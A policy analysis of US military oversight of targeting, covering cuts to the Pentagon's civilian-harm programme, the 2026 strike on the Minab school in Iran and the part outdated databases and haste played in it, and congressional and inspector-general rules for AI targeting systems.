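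In early 2025, Hegseth asked the commands whether they preferred to cut the staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut. The two commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) describes the commanders' objections as unanimous. All of them did oppose abolition, but most accepted a large cut because the other options they were given were worse.

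Central Command warned that losing its specialists would increase the risk of attacking the wrong targets. Joint Staff officials told the inspector general much the same, and added that such mistakes waste munitions and prolong wars. These warnings carry more weight than an organisation's usual defence of its own staff, because the officers had little to gain by contradicting a secretary who regarded the programme as "woke".

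In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Seventy is 35% of 200, so this would roughly bring back the smaller programme that nine commands had chosen a year earlier. It was still a proposal at the end of August.

### An AI assistant for a smaller staff

The center was developing an AI assistant while it was losing more than three-quarters of its staff. According to The Intercept, the prototype uses AskSage, the Army's platform for AI models, to help military staff quickly analyse data about civilians near an operation. In one Army training exercise it reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%, and several other units have asked for access. The center also helped develop a tool in Maven that gives commands a fuller picture of civilian life. A defence official called it a "better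 layer of protection".

A 97% reduction would shorten a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That could allow a command with only one specialist to assess many more targets. But the figure measures speed, and The Intercept gives no figure for accuracy. An exercise is a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers can decide where the imaginary civilians are and count how many the assistant misses.

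The assistant also depends on data that fewer people now collect. If nobody records that a market has opened in an old depot, the software can produce the same wrong assessment much faster. A specialist who calls an aid group in the city may learn something that no database contains.

The abandoned database would have let commands compare mistakes and look for patterns. Some commands now struggle even to receive reports of harm. After the American attack on Venezuela in January, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which had no procedure for accepting it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the nine-person center.

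In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a Senate committee that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing them, and that only the strike on a school in Minab matched an American attack. A weekend is very little time to assess so many incidents, but the quick review also suggests that the command could have started earlier.

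### The dismissed lawyers

On 21 February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was looking for new judge advocates general for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He fired two, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force, though people often describe this as three dismissals. The Navy's top lawyer had already retired, The Journal reports, and the admiral doing his job stayed in place.

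Hegseth said he fired top military lawyers because they were not well suited to their jobs, but it is unclear how he evaluated them, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth says he fired top military lawyers because they weren't well suited* (2025). He also said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Berger had reportedly questioned the legality of using the Texas National Guard for immigration enforcement and of the mass firings of government workers early in Trump's term. Officials ignored him or told him to "stop meddling", The Independent reports.

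Neither of those disputes was about a military strike. Judge advocates general advise the leaders of their services on matters such as personnel and legislation. They do not advise commanders in the field on operations, so dismissing them did not remove a lawyer from any targeting team.

The dismissals could still affect advice on targets indirectly. A captain who sees a general lose his job after raising legal doubts may not question whether a warehouse is a lawful target. In Feaver's terms, Hegseth increased the penalty an officer can expect for objecting. He also strengthened his influence over the replacements, according to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*. The new Army and Air Force lawyers came from the reserves, a break with tradition.

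These are good reasons to expect lawyers to be more cautious, but they do not show that any lawyer has approved a strike he would once have opposed. Military lawyers may also have been a weaker check than people assumed. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from being a strong defence against misuse of the military.

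Hegseth's later changes could even help, because he wants judge advocates to concentrate on areas such as operational law and the law of armed conflict. In March 2026, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) ordered a review of how the services divide legal work between judge advocates and civilian lawyers. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that Hegseth called the legal offices "bloated, duplicative" and said judge advocates should be advising commanders where "seconds and minutes count".

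Moving a judge advocate from routine administrative work to a targeting team would give the team another legal opinion without the Pentagon hiring anyone. But experts told Federal News Network that the review could drive out experienced lawyers. More time with commanders will also do little good if the lawyers are afraid to tell them no.

### Did the specialists save lives?

The Army called the civilian-harm programme redundant in a February 2025 memo. According to ProPublica, other critics argue that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly.

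The claim of duplication is partly right. Lawyers, no-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm all existed before 2022. In May 2021 an earlier inspector general's report found that Central Command followed the required procedures before strikes, but that its records and reports of civilian casualties needed improvement. Three months later, the Kabul strike killed ten civilians. The programme therefore probably duplicated more of the work done before strikes than of the work of learning from mistakes. The complaint about delay would be more convincing with examples of targets that escaped while commanders waited for a specialist.

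Evidence that the specialists reduced harm comes mainly from people who worked with them. ProPublica reported that General Dan Caine, in written answers before the Senate confirmed him, said commanders had seen benefits from the programme. Admiral Frank Bradley ordered detailed reviews of mistaken strikes when he led the Joint Special Operations Command and used the findings to require changes, according to notes by Wes Bryant. Bryant worked at the center and lost his job in the cuts. Neither account includes a count of deaths avoided.

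In March 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to evaluate the effect of the action plan. Doing so could have produced better evidence, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation while the leaders who had created the programme were still in charge.

Casualty figures cannot settle the question either. The Pentagon acknowledges killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting attacks on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen alone. These deaths coincided with the cuts, but the Trump administration had also ordered more strikes, widened the categories of people and places forces could attack, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

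ProPublica reports that 21 American strikes in Somalia killed 189 people in 2024, and that at least 125 strikes killed as many as 359 in the first year of Trump's second term. These totals do not separate civilians from fighters. Deaths per strike fell from nine to about three, but this does not prove that the cuts made strikes safer, just as the deaths in Yemen do not prove that the cuts made them more dangerous.

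In March, some former officials told ProPublica that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. But in July, ProPublica reported that current and former staff thought it was impossible to know whether a stronger team could have prevented the deaths in Yemen and Iran.

The specialists probably reduced harm, because they could give commanders information that the targeting staff lacked, and the commands wanted to keep them. The size of the effect is unknown. If the Pentagon restores 70 of these posts, commands could record each target a specialist questions, how long the answer takes, and whether the specialist was right.

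## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base but had been separate from it for about ten years. Several offices had a chance to notice that it was a school, and nobody had to identify it in seconds. The strike is therefore a test of how the Pentagon's checks work when people had time to use them.

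By late July the Pentagon had not published its investigation. The best accounts of the error rely on anonymous officials, satellite images and video.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, and that the building had gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Officials told the newspaper that the building was not always a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened there.

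The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017 and that new walls closed off a medical clinic in 2022. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had been online for years, so an analyst could also have found it without satellite images.

The base next to the school was a lawful target. Ten days after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. But *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026), a legal analysis for the Asser Institute, finds nothing to suggest that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

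### The attack and the number of dead

The first missile hit between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports 170 to 264 pupils present and three missile strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children into an interior prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles, which hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy.

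There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. A video verified by the New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. On 4 March the Pentagon displayed a map of its strikes with a mark where Minab is. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March. On 11 March the Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

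Counts of the dead range from at least 157 to 182. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) and Airwars both give the minimum of 157, and the paper also says who the victims were. The Times, NPR (2026) and CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attribute the higher figures to Iranian officials and state media.

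| Origin of the figure | Killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars' own assessment, updated 8 October | At least 157, and at least 95 wounded | Airwars |
| Two international lawyers, July | At least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff | Woodcock and Dorsey |
| Iranian state media, early March | 165 | NPR |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175, most of them children | The New York Times |
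| Iranian state media, by July | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |

The sources differ more on how many of the dead were children than on the total death toll. Iranian state media count 48 more children than Woodcock and Dorsey do, but fewer adults.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building as a military site when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create coordinates for the missiles, according to the New York Times. In March the investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information, or why nobody had double-checked the data.

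The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

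That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The GAO pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

Both systems warned users that entries on Iranian targets needed updating. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarized CNN's report in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). According to that summary, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. They had not reached many lower-priority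 targets, including the school, when the war started.

Updating the launchers first was sensible, but approving the remaining targets without updating them was a worse decision. A commander might have good reason to hit a naval base in the first wave, before its boats could put to sea. But because the school could not move, he could have attacked the base's other buildings and left the school until someone had looked at it.

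The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and play area were already there, so the age of the images may not fully explain the strike. Someone may have mistaken the school for the base they expected to see, or nobody may have looked closely.

### What happened at each check

| Check | What happened | Main weakness |
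|---|---|---|
| Repeated reviews of the target | Reviewers kept the military label | Same bad data |
| The 2019 analyst's note | It was right, but never reached the target database | No link between systems |
| Warnings to update old entries | Commanders reportedly went ahead anyway | Hurried |
| Central Command's verification | Officers reportedly did not compare the entry with current images | Hurried, with the same bad data |
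| Optional vetting of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | Unknown |
| Last review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | If it took place, nobody stopped the strike | Probably the same bad data |
| Legal advice | Any lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would have seen a military site | Same bad data |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Most had lost their posts | Largely absent |

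Most of the checks in this long series relied on one database entry, just as the three reviewers in the invented example relied on one faulty source. The 2019 analyst was the exception, having looked at the site and seen something new.

Just Security notes that a legal review based on the DIA's label could not have revealed the mistake. A lawyer could still have taken a few seconds to ask how old the information was, but a useful answer would have required someone to find a recent image.

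The optional vetting might have helped, since it is meant to test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven and then the military's first AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

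Wes Bryant, the former civilian-protection analyst, was equally critical. He told The Intercept (2026) that targeting officers commonly worked with outdated images, but that the first image and data are only the start of their work. By his account, officers knew how to handle old data.

### What is known about AI

Early suspicion fell on Maven and Claude, and investigators examined whether software had caused the error. Officials told the New York Times that this was unlikely and that human error was the probable cause.

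Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. This fits the 2019 note, which shows that the building was labeled as military long before anyone connected Claude to Maven.

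Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. But someone would have had to ask it to do so. He reports that a reviewer who sees something odd can, by common practice, send a target for computer-vision analysis that looks for changes between images. It is unclear whether anyone did this at Minab. A reviewer who trusted the old label would have had no reason to request the analysis, so it would be more useful if it ran automatically on every fixed target. Some targeting experts want a similar automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps.

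A program that relied on the same database could also have made things worse. Just Security warns that Maven might have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". There is no public evidence that it did, and it is not known whether Maven displayed or ranked the school as a target, or whether anyone used Claude to summarise the file. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

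Bo argues that if investigators find that AI played a part, responsibility will be harder to trace, but people will still bear it. Planners choose which data such a system uses and can have it flag old information. She considers failing to set this up properly a breach of the duty to take precautions.

### Comparing the explanations

The fault in the databases is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for both the wrong label and the failure of a correct observation from 2019 to have any effect. Such faults also predate Hegseth, the staff cuts and the military's use of language models. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, after the CIA relied on old maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much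 work.

Several anonymous sources describe haste, which, unlike the old data, explains why officers used an entry that carried a warning. Some of these sources may want to blame senior commanders for a failure they shared, but their account is specific and fits the lack of verification that the Times reported in March. Haste and a bad database could together have caused the strike, even if AI and the staff cuts played no part.

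The staff cuts may still have removed a chance to prevent the strike, since a civilian-harm specialist mapping Minab before the war could have found the school's website. But the wrong label went uncorrected from 2022 to early 2025, while the programme was growing. It is not known whether a full team would have reached this building before the war.

The military also had an older shortage of targeting staff. Shanahan said targeting had declined as a career over the two decades when the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Restoring the civilian-harm posts would not fill the targeting jobs.

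AI may have contributed to the strike by letting the military plan for so many targets that people had no time to check the less important ones. This is more plausible than the claim that software picked the school, which is the weakest of the explanations involving AI. Analysts did run out of time before the first strikes, but nobody has shown that a shorter target list would have been checked more thoroughly or would have left the school out.

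The case therefore supports some parts of the argument about weaker oversight better than others. Pressure from senior leaders seems to have shortened deliberation, and commanders who bypassed a warning accepted more risk to people they could not see. The evidence that leaders heard a narrower range of views is mixed, because the most important objection was lost in an unconnected computer system in 2019, under earlier leaders.

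### The duty to verify a target

Under the law of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Just Security explains that this rule, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, is also customary law and so binds countries outside the treaty. Feasibility depends on the time and resources available. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the standard with relying on years-old data about a fixed building when unclassified images showed its new use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

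The rule of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm, could not make up for that failure. A planner who believed the school was an empty military building would have expected almost no civilian harm and judged the strike proportionate.

The American view is that an attack is lawful if those responsible had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. The dispute here is over whether that belief was reasonable. Law professor Adil Haque called the decision to go ahead with such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams.

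Not every breach of the law of war is a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation after examining videos, photographs and about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years. According to Just Security, a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, is unlikely to succeed. The United States is not a party to the treaty, and the relevant crime requires intent to attack civilians, so negligence is not enough. Bo, however, argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failures at Minab were so obvious that planners would struggle to deny having knowingly accepted the risk.

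The database warnings strengthen Bo's argument somewhat, because commanders who bypassed them knew their information might be wrong. But the reported warnings were about the age of entries and did not identify this building as a school. Without proof that someone knew it was a school, or knowingly accepted the risk that it was, a charge of deliberately attacking civilians looks weak.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that someone knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform it, but they would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so prosecutors could not charge a civilian analyst or a political appointee with it. They would also have to show that a particular person failed in their duty, which is difficult when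 so many people relied on the same entry.

The later missiles raise a separate legal question, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. There could be a further breach if someone learned the result of the first hit in time to stop the next, or if planners had programmed all the missiles without any chance to reassess.

### The unpublished investigation

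An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week and that these pointed to American responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available images and intelligence.

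Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike. One said leaders feared repeating an embarrassment from 2025, when a third-stage review contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The DIA had begun that review without waiting for a request, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, so the agency has good reason to wait for an order.

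Another official gave a more defensible reason, saying the Pentagon wanted someone with no part in the strike to investigate it. The DIA had supplied the faulty label, so it would have been reviewing its own work. Still, its analysts could have gathered evidence for an outside investigator, and one source said the two inquiries could have run at the same time.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to an unnamed general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, and they were still there in mid-July. The official told Cohen that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more study. Central Command controlled what happened to the findings, even though the investigator was independent of it.

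Trump has accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake may have been to blame, but said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." A UN fact-finding group has opened its own investigation, Middle East Eye reports. In a letter on 24 July, Kaine asked Hegseth to say by 14 August when he would release the report, who still had to approve it, and how analysts can raise doubts about a target. Neither the letter nor Cohen's article mentions any disciplinary action.

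Secrecy also limits what the military can learn from the strike. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though the information could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran. Many other entries in the database were just as old when the war began.

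## Congress and inspectors general

Senator Kaine could ask for the Minab findings, but Hegseth had no legal duty to answer a letter from one senator. Congress as a whole can pass laws, withhold money, require reports, summon officials and send auditors to examine a programme. None of these tools stops a particular strike, and members usually learn about strikes afterwards. Congress affects decisions on military AI mainly through the rules it writes beforehand and the questions officials expect to face later.

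### Money, hearings and reports

A secretary can rewrite a directive on his own but cannot change a statute that way. Many laws on military AI pass as parts of the NDAA because, as Basumallik and colleagues explain, it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year. The NDAA authorises spending, while separate appropriations laws provide the money.

Congress can put strong pressure on the Pentagon by refusing to fund a weapon, such as a drone, until it receives a test report, but troops then have to wait for the weapon. Withholding travel money puts pressure on officials without delaying equipment. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, would limit the Air Force secretary's office to 85% of its travel money until the secretary delivers a plan for sustaining the Minuteman III nuclear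 missile.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress had already withheld a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited video of American attacks on boats. Lawmakers have also tried to withhold his travel money until the Pentagon releases its investigations of civilian harm.

The sums are small for a department of this size, and the wording of such a condition matters. If it covered only finished investigations, officials could avoid it by leaving the Minab inquiry unfinished. A fixed date for handing over preliminary findings would be harder to avoid.

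Hearings can work faster. Admiral Cooper's team assessed the reported strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools in the few days between his Senate and House hearings in May, and the prospect of the second hearing may have prompted the review.

The usefulness of a reporting duty depends on its wording. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to prepare for much more advanced AI and its risks. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. The act does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee, and it provides no staff or budget. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it may meet only three or four times before then.

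The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. This definition would include a widely used email assistant but not a targeting program used by 50 special-operations staff, even though a mistake by the targeting program could kill someone.

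### The Senate committee's rules for AI weapons

The Senate committee finished its 2027 bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill's section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The section adds rules for these weapons, but it also makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the section, perhaps more easily because of that policy.

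The most important change is that the committee's rules, unlike Directive 3000.09, would apply to AI software that helps confirm a target, track it, or decide whether and how to attack it. The Maven Smart System does much of this.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's June text |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | Not covered | Covered if it supports lethal targeting |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
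| Who must approve | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research or someone the secretary chooses, after consulting the vice chairman |
| Later reviews | After substantial changes | When an approval expires after three years |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary can grant them for urgent military need | No procedure |

The Arms Control Association describes this as writing the existing review into law. Many of the questions are the same, but fewer officials would have to agree. The under secretary for policy would no longer have a say, and the vice chairman would advise rather than approve. The secretary could choose any reviewer, including the drone manager, who is responsible for delivering the weapons. The committee would extend the review to many more systems but make it less independent.

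The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, stop it at any stage and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They should know enough about its condition and how it reaches decisions to understand what it is doing. They would also take regular tests in identifying targets without the software, and could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

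The weapon or program would have to keep records of the data behind each target, its own reasoning and the operator's actions. At Minab, such records might have shown whether Maven displayed the school as a target and who dismissed a warning about old data.

Records also make it practical to check a sample of strikes. Suppose a military attacks 13,000 targets, as the United States did in Iran, and 2% of them (an invented figure) are mistakes. An auditor who examined 130 at random would have about a 93% chance of including at least one mistake, because 1 − 0.98¹³⁰ ≈ 0.93. The auditor would still need evidence from outside the targeting system, such as a recent photograph, to recognise the mistake. In Feaver's terms, sampling would deter careless commanders more than careless analysts, because each analyst would face only a 1% chance that an auditor picked a given target, while the commander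 responsible for all of them could expect the audit to find something.

The director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure realistic tests of every system the rules cover, whichever purchasing route it took. That would include the "middle tier" projects that the office mostly does not oversee now, but it would add a lot of work for an office that Hegseth has cut sharply.

The Pentagon would also keep a central record of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which software chose a target the commander did not intend, even if nobody attacked it. Near misses let staff study what went wrong before anyone dies. An analyst who rejects a hospital that the software has labelled a barracks may save that hospital, and reporting the error could lead engineers to correct it elsewhere.

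The committee wants this record to resemble aviation safety reporting. Civilian pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not license or punish them, and those who promptly report an honest mistake often receive some protection from penalties. The committee would put the military record under the secretary instead. Staff may be less willing to report problems if the department that receives the reports also decides their promotions.

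The bill would also require suppliers to make their AI cite the sources behind its output. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a summary of a building came from one database entry, although the bill does not explicitly require the citation to include the entry's date. Another section would require research comparing how well military staff work with and without AI. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law and could help fill the gap left by experiments on cadets and volunteers.

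### Gaps in the Senate text

The bill requires supervision, shut-off controls and records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Supervision and shut-off controls need only be "appropriate given system design". A missile with no radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so the design exception is partly unavoidable. But a manufacturer could leave out the link to save money and then argue that a shut-off control did not suit the design.

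The definition of an autonomous weapon has a larger gap. It excludes a weapon whose only autonomy is guiding itself to a "target class" that a person chose before or at launch. The Army's hypothetical loitering munition needs senior review today because a model of vehicle is too broad to count as a selected target. Under the committee's definition, the Army could argue that the weapon is not autonomous, since a soldier chose the class at launch.

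The committee's list of exemptions also includes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is not a weapon, so Pentagon lawyers could cite this exemption to avoid the new rules on targeting software. Other lawyers would argue, probably more persuasively, that the bill expressly covers such software, since Congress is unlikely to write rules for it and then exempt all of it. Clearer wording would prevent the dispute.

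The bill would also sort AI software into two levels of risk, and only software in the higher level would have to meet the testing requirements in full. Software is in the higher level if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the military's ability to carry out the mission. Harm to civilians is not one of the criteria, although it appears in the bill's explanation of why the levels exist. A program that correctly nominated every missile launcher as a target but also wrongly nominated a school might therefore count as low-risk.

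Finally, nothing in the section may be read to prevent rapid deployment of AI in "a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee did not address the directive's existing waiver procedure. The crisis clause could replace that procedure, with fewer safeguards. An official who relied on the clause might not need the deputy secretary's agreement or have to notify Congress. The Iran war would have qualified from its first day, when it was most important to know whether the software worked.

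### The House version and separate bills

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June, after heated debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill was less detailed on autonomy. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09, and require it to set up procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

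The Pentagon would decide most of the details, but the House committee addressed an earlier stage of targeting than the Senate text does. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, committee members worried that AI might generate target lists or plans for operations, and wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. The Senate text begins with confirming a target, so it might not cover software that only suggests buildings for analysts to consider, even though that software can determine which buildings they never look at.

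Democrats introduced most of the separate bills. Senator Mark Kelly worked on one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the Senate committee used large parts of it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin made their own proposals.

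The bills differ most clearly on nuclear weapons and surveillance. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that ban. Under the committee's bill, software could still select the cities or bases to attack, or warn a president that enemy missiles were on their way. A president with ten minutes and no other information would formally make the decision but might depend entirely on the software.

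The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text on surveillance less specific than the other Democratic proposals. The text would ban the use of AI to track or profile people in the United States, except for activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". This exception resembles the "lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected. The ban may also have little effect, because another clause limits the whole section to lethal autonomous weapons and lethal targeting, which do not include most surveillance software.

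### The December text

The House passed its bill on 22 July. The next day the Senate dropped a motion to begin debating its own, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Negotiators therefore worked from the House-passed bill and a Senate bill that had passed only in committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

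The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of the office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had taken off its website. The negotiators also kept the Senate committee's proposed section on an alternative way of testing certain programmes.

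Zengerle (2026) reports in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that other measures, which would have integrated the American and Israeli militaries more closely and increased intelligence sharing, were dropped. Negotiators can remove or rewrite anything a committee approved, so the June rules on autonomous weapons are only a proposal and don't show what the final law will contain.

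This way of legislating also affects oversight, because a few committee leaders and their staff settle the wording before other members vote on an enormous bill that also covers pay, ships and forests. A senator who objected to the phrase "target class" at that stage would have little chance of changing it without delaying the rest of the bill.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can often see records that a congressional committee would struggle to obtain. Congress created these offices in many federal agencies in 1978 and added one for the Pentagon in 1982. The president nominates the Pentagon's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The office has its own investigators, can subpoena documents, and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense.

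The Defense Department's inspector general can recommend changes but not order them. The under secretary for policy rejected the main recommendation in its May 2026 evaluation of the civilian-harm programme. The evaluation took 19 months from start to publication. That pace can suit a study of staffing, but engineers might replace a targeting model several times before investigators finished evaluating it.

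Unlike most agency heads, the secretary also has the legal power to stop an audit or investigation that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive information, if he judges this necessary for national security. Much of what an investigator would want to know about Maven probably falls into those categories. If the secretary uses this power, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days.

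On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump gave no such notice, and the emails to those he dismissed mentioned only "changing priorities". Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight, because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

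The law therefore delays an inspector general's dismissal by a month and brings it some publicity, but does not prevent it. Congress can object, hold a hearing or block the next nominee, but a president whose party controls Congress may not fear any of these. The dismissals also showed other inspectors general that they could lose their jobs without having done anything wrong.

The Pentagon inspector general's office still criticized the department's leadership. In December 2025, under an acting head, it published a report on Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share details of planned strikes in Yemen. The report found that he had broken Pentagon rules and put the operation and its pilots at risk. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee had jointly requested the inquiry. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement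 instead.

The Signal report and the civilian-harm evaluation are good evidence that the office's staff will still criticise the secretary, but weaker evidence about what the office chooses to investigate. Senators asked for the Signal inquiry, which made it hard to avoid. An acting inspector general who hopes to keep the job might be slower to open an unrequested inquiry into a favoured drone programme, and outsiders would not know if that inquiry never began.

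### How much to put into law

One argument for setting a minimum standard in statute is that Hegseth can rewrite the present rules, in Directive 3000.09, without a vote in Congress. A statute would also narrow what counts as "any lawful use" in the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the 2027 NDAA for this purpose.

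Congress may write definitions into law before anyone knows which ones will matter. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 directive with drones and missiles in mind, and by 2026 language models were helping to nominate targets. A statute from 2012 might still apply only to drones. To reduce this risk, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could keep some power to waive the rules and let a detailed law expire after one or two years, so that members have to reconsider it.

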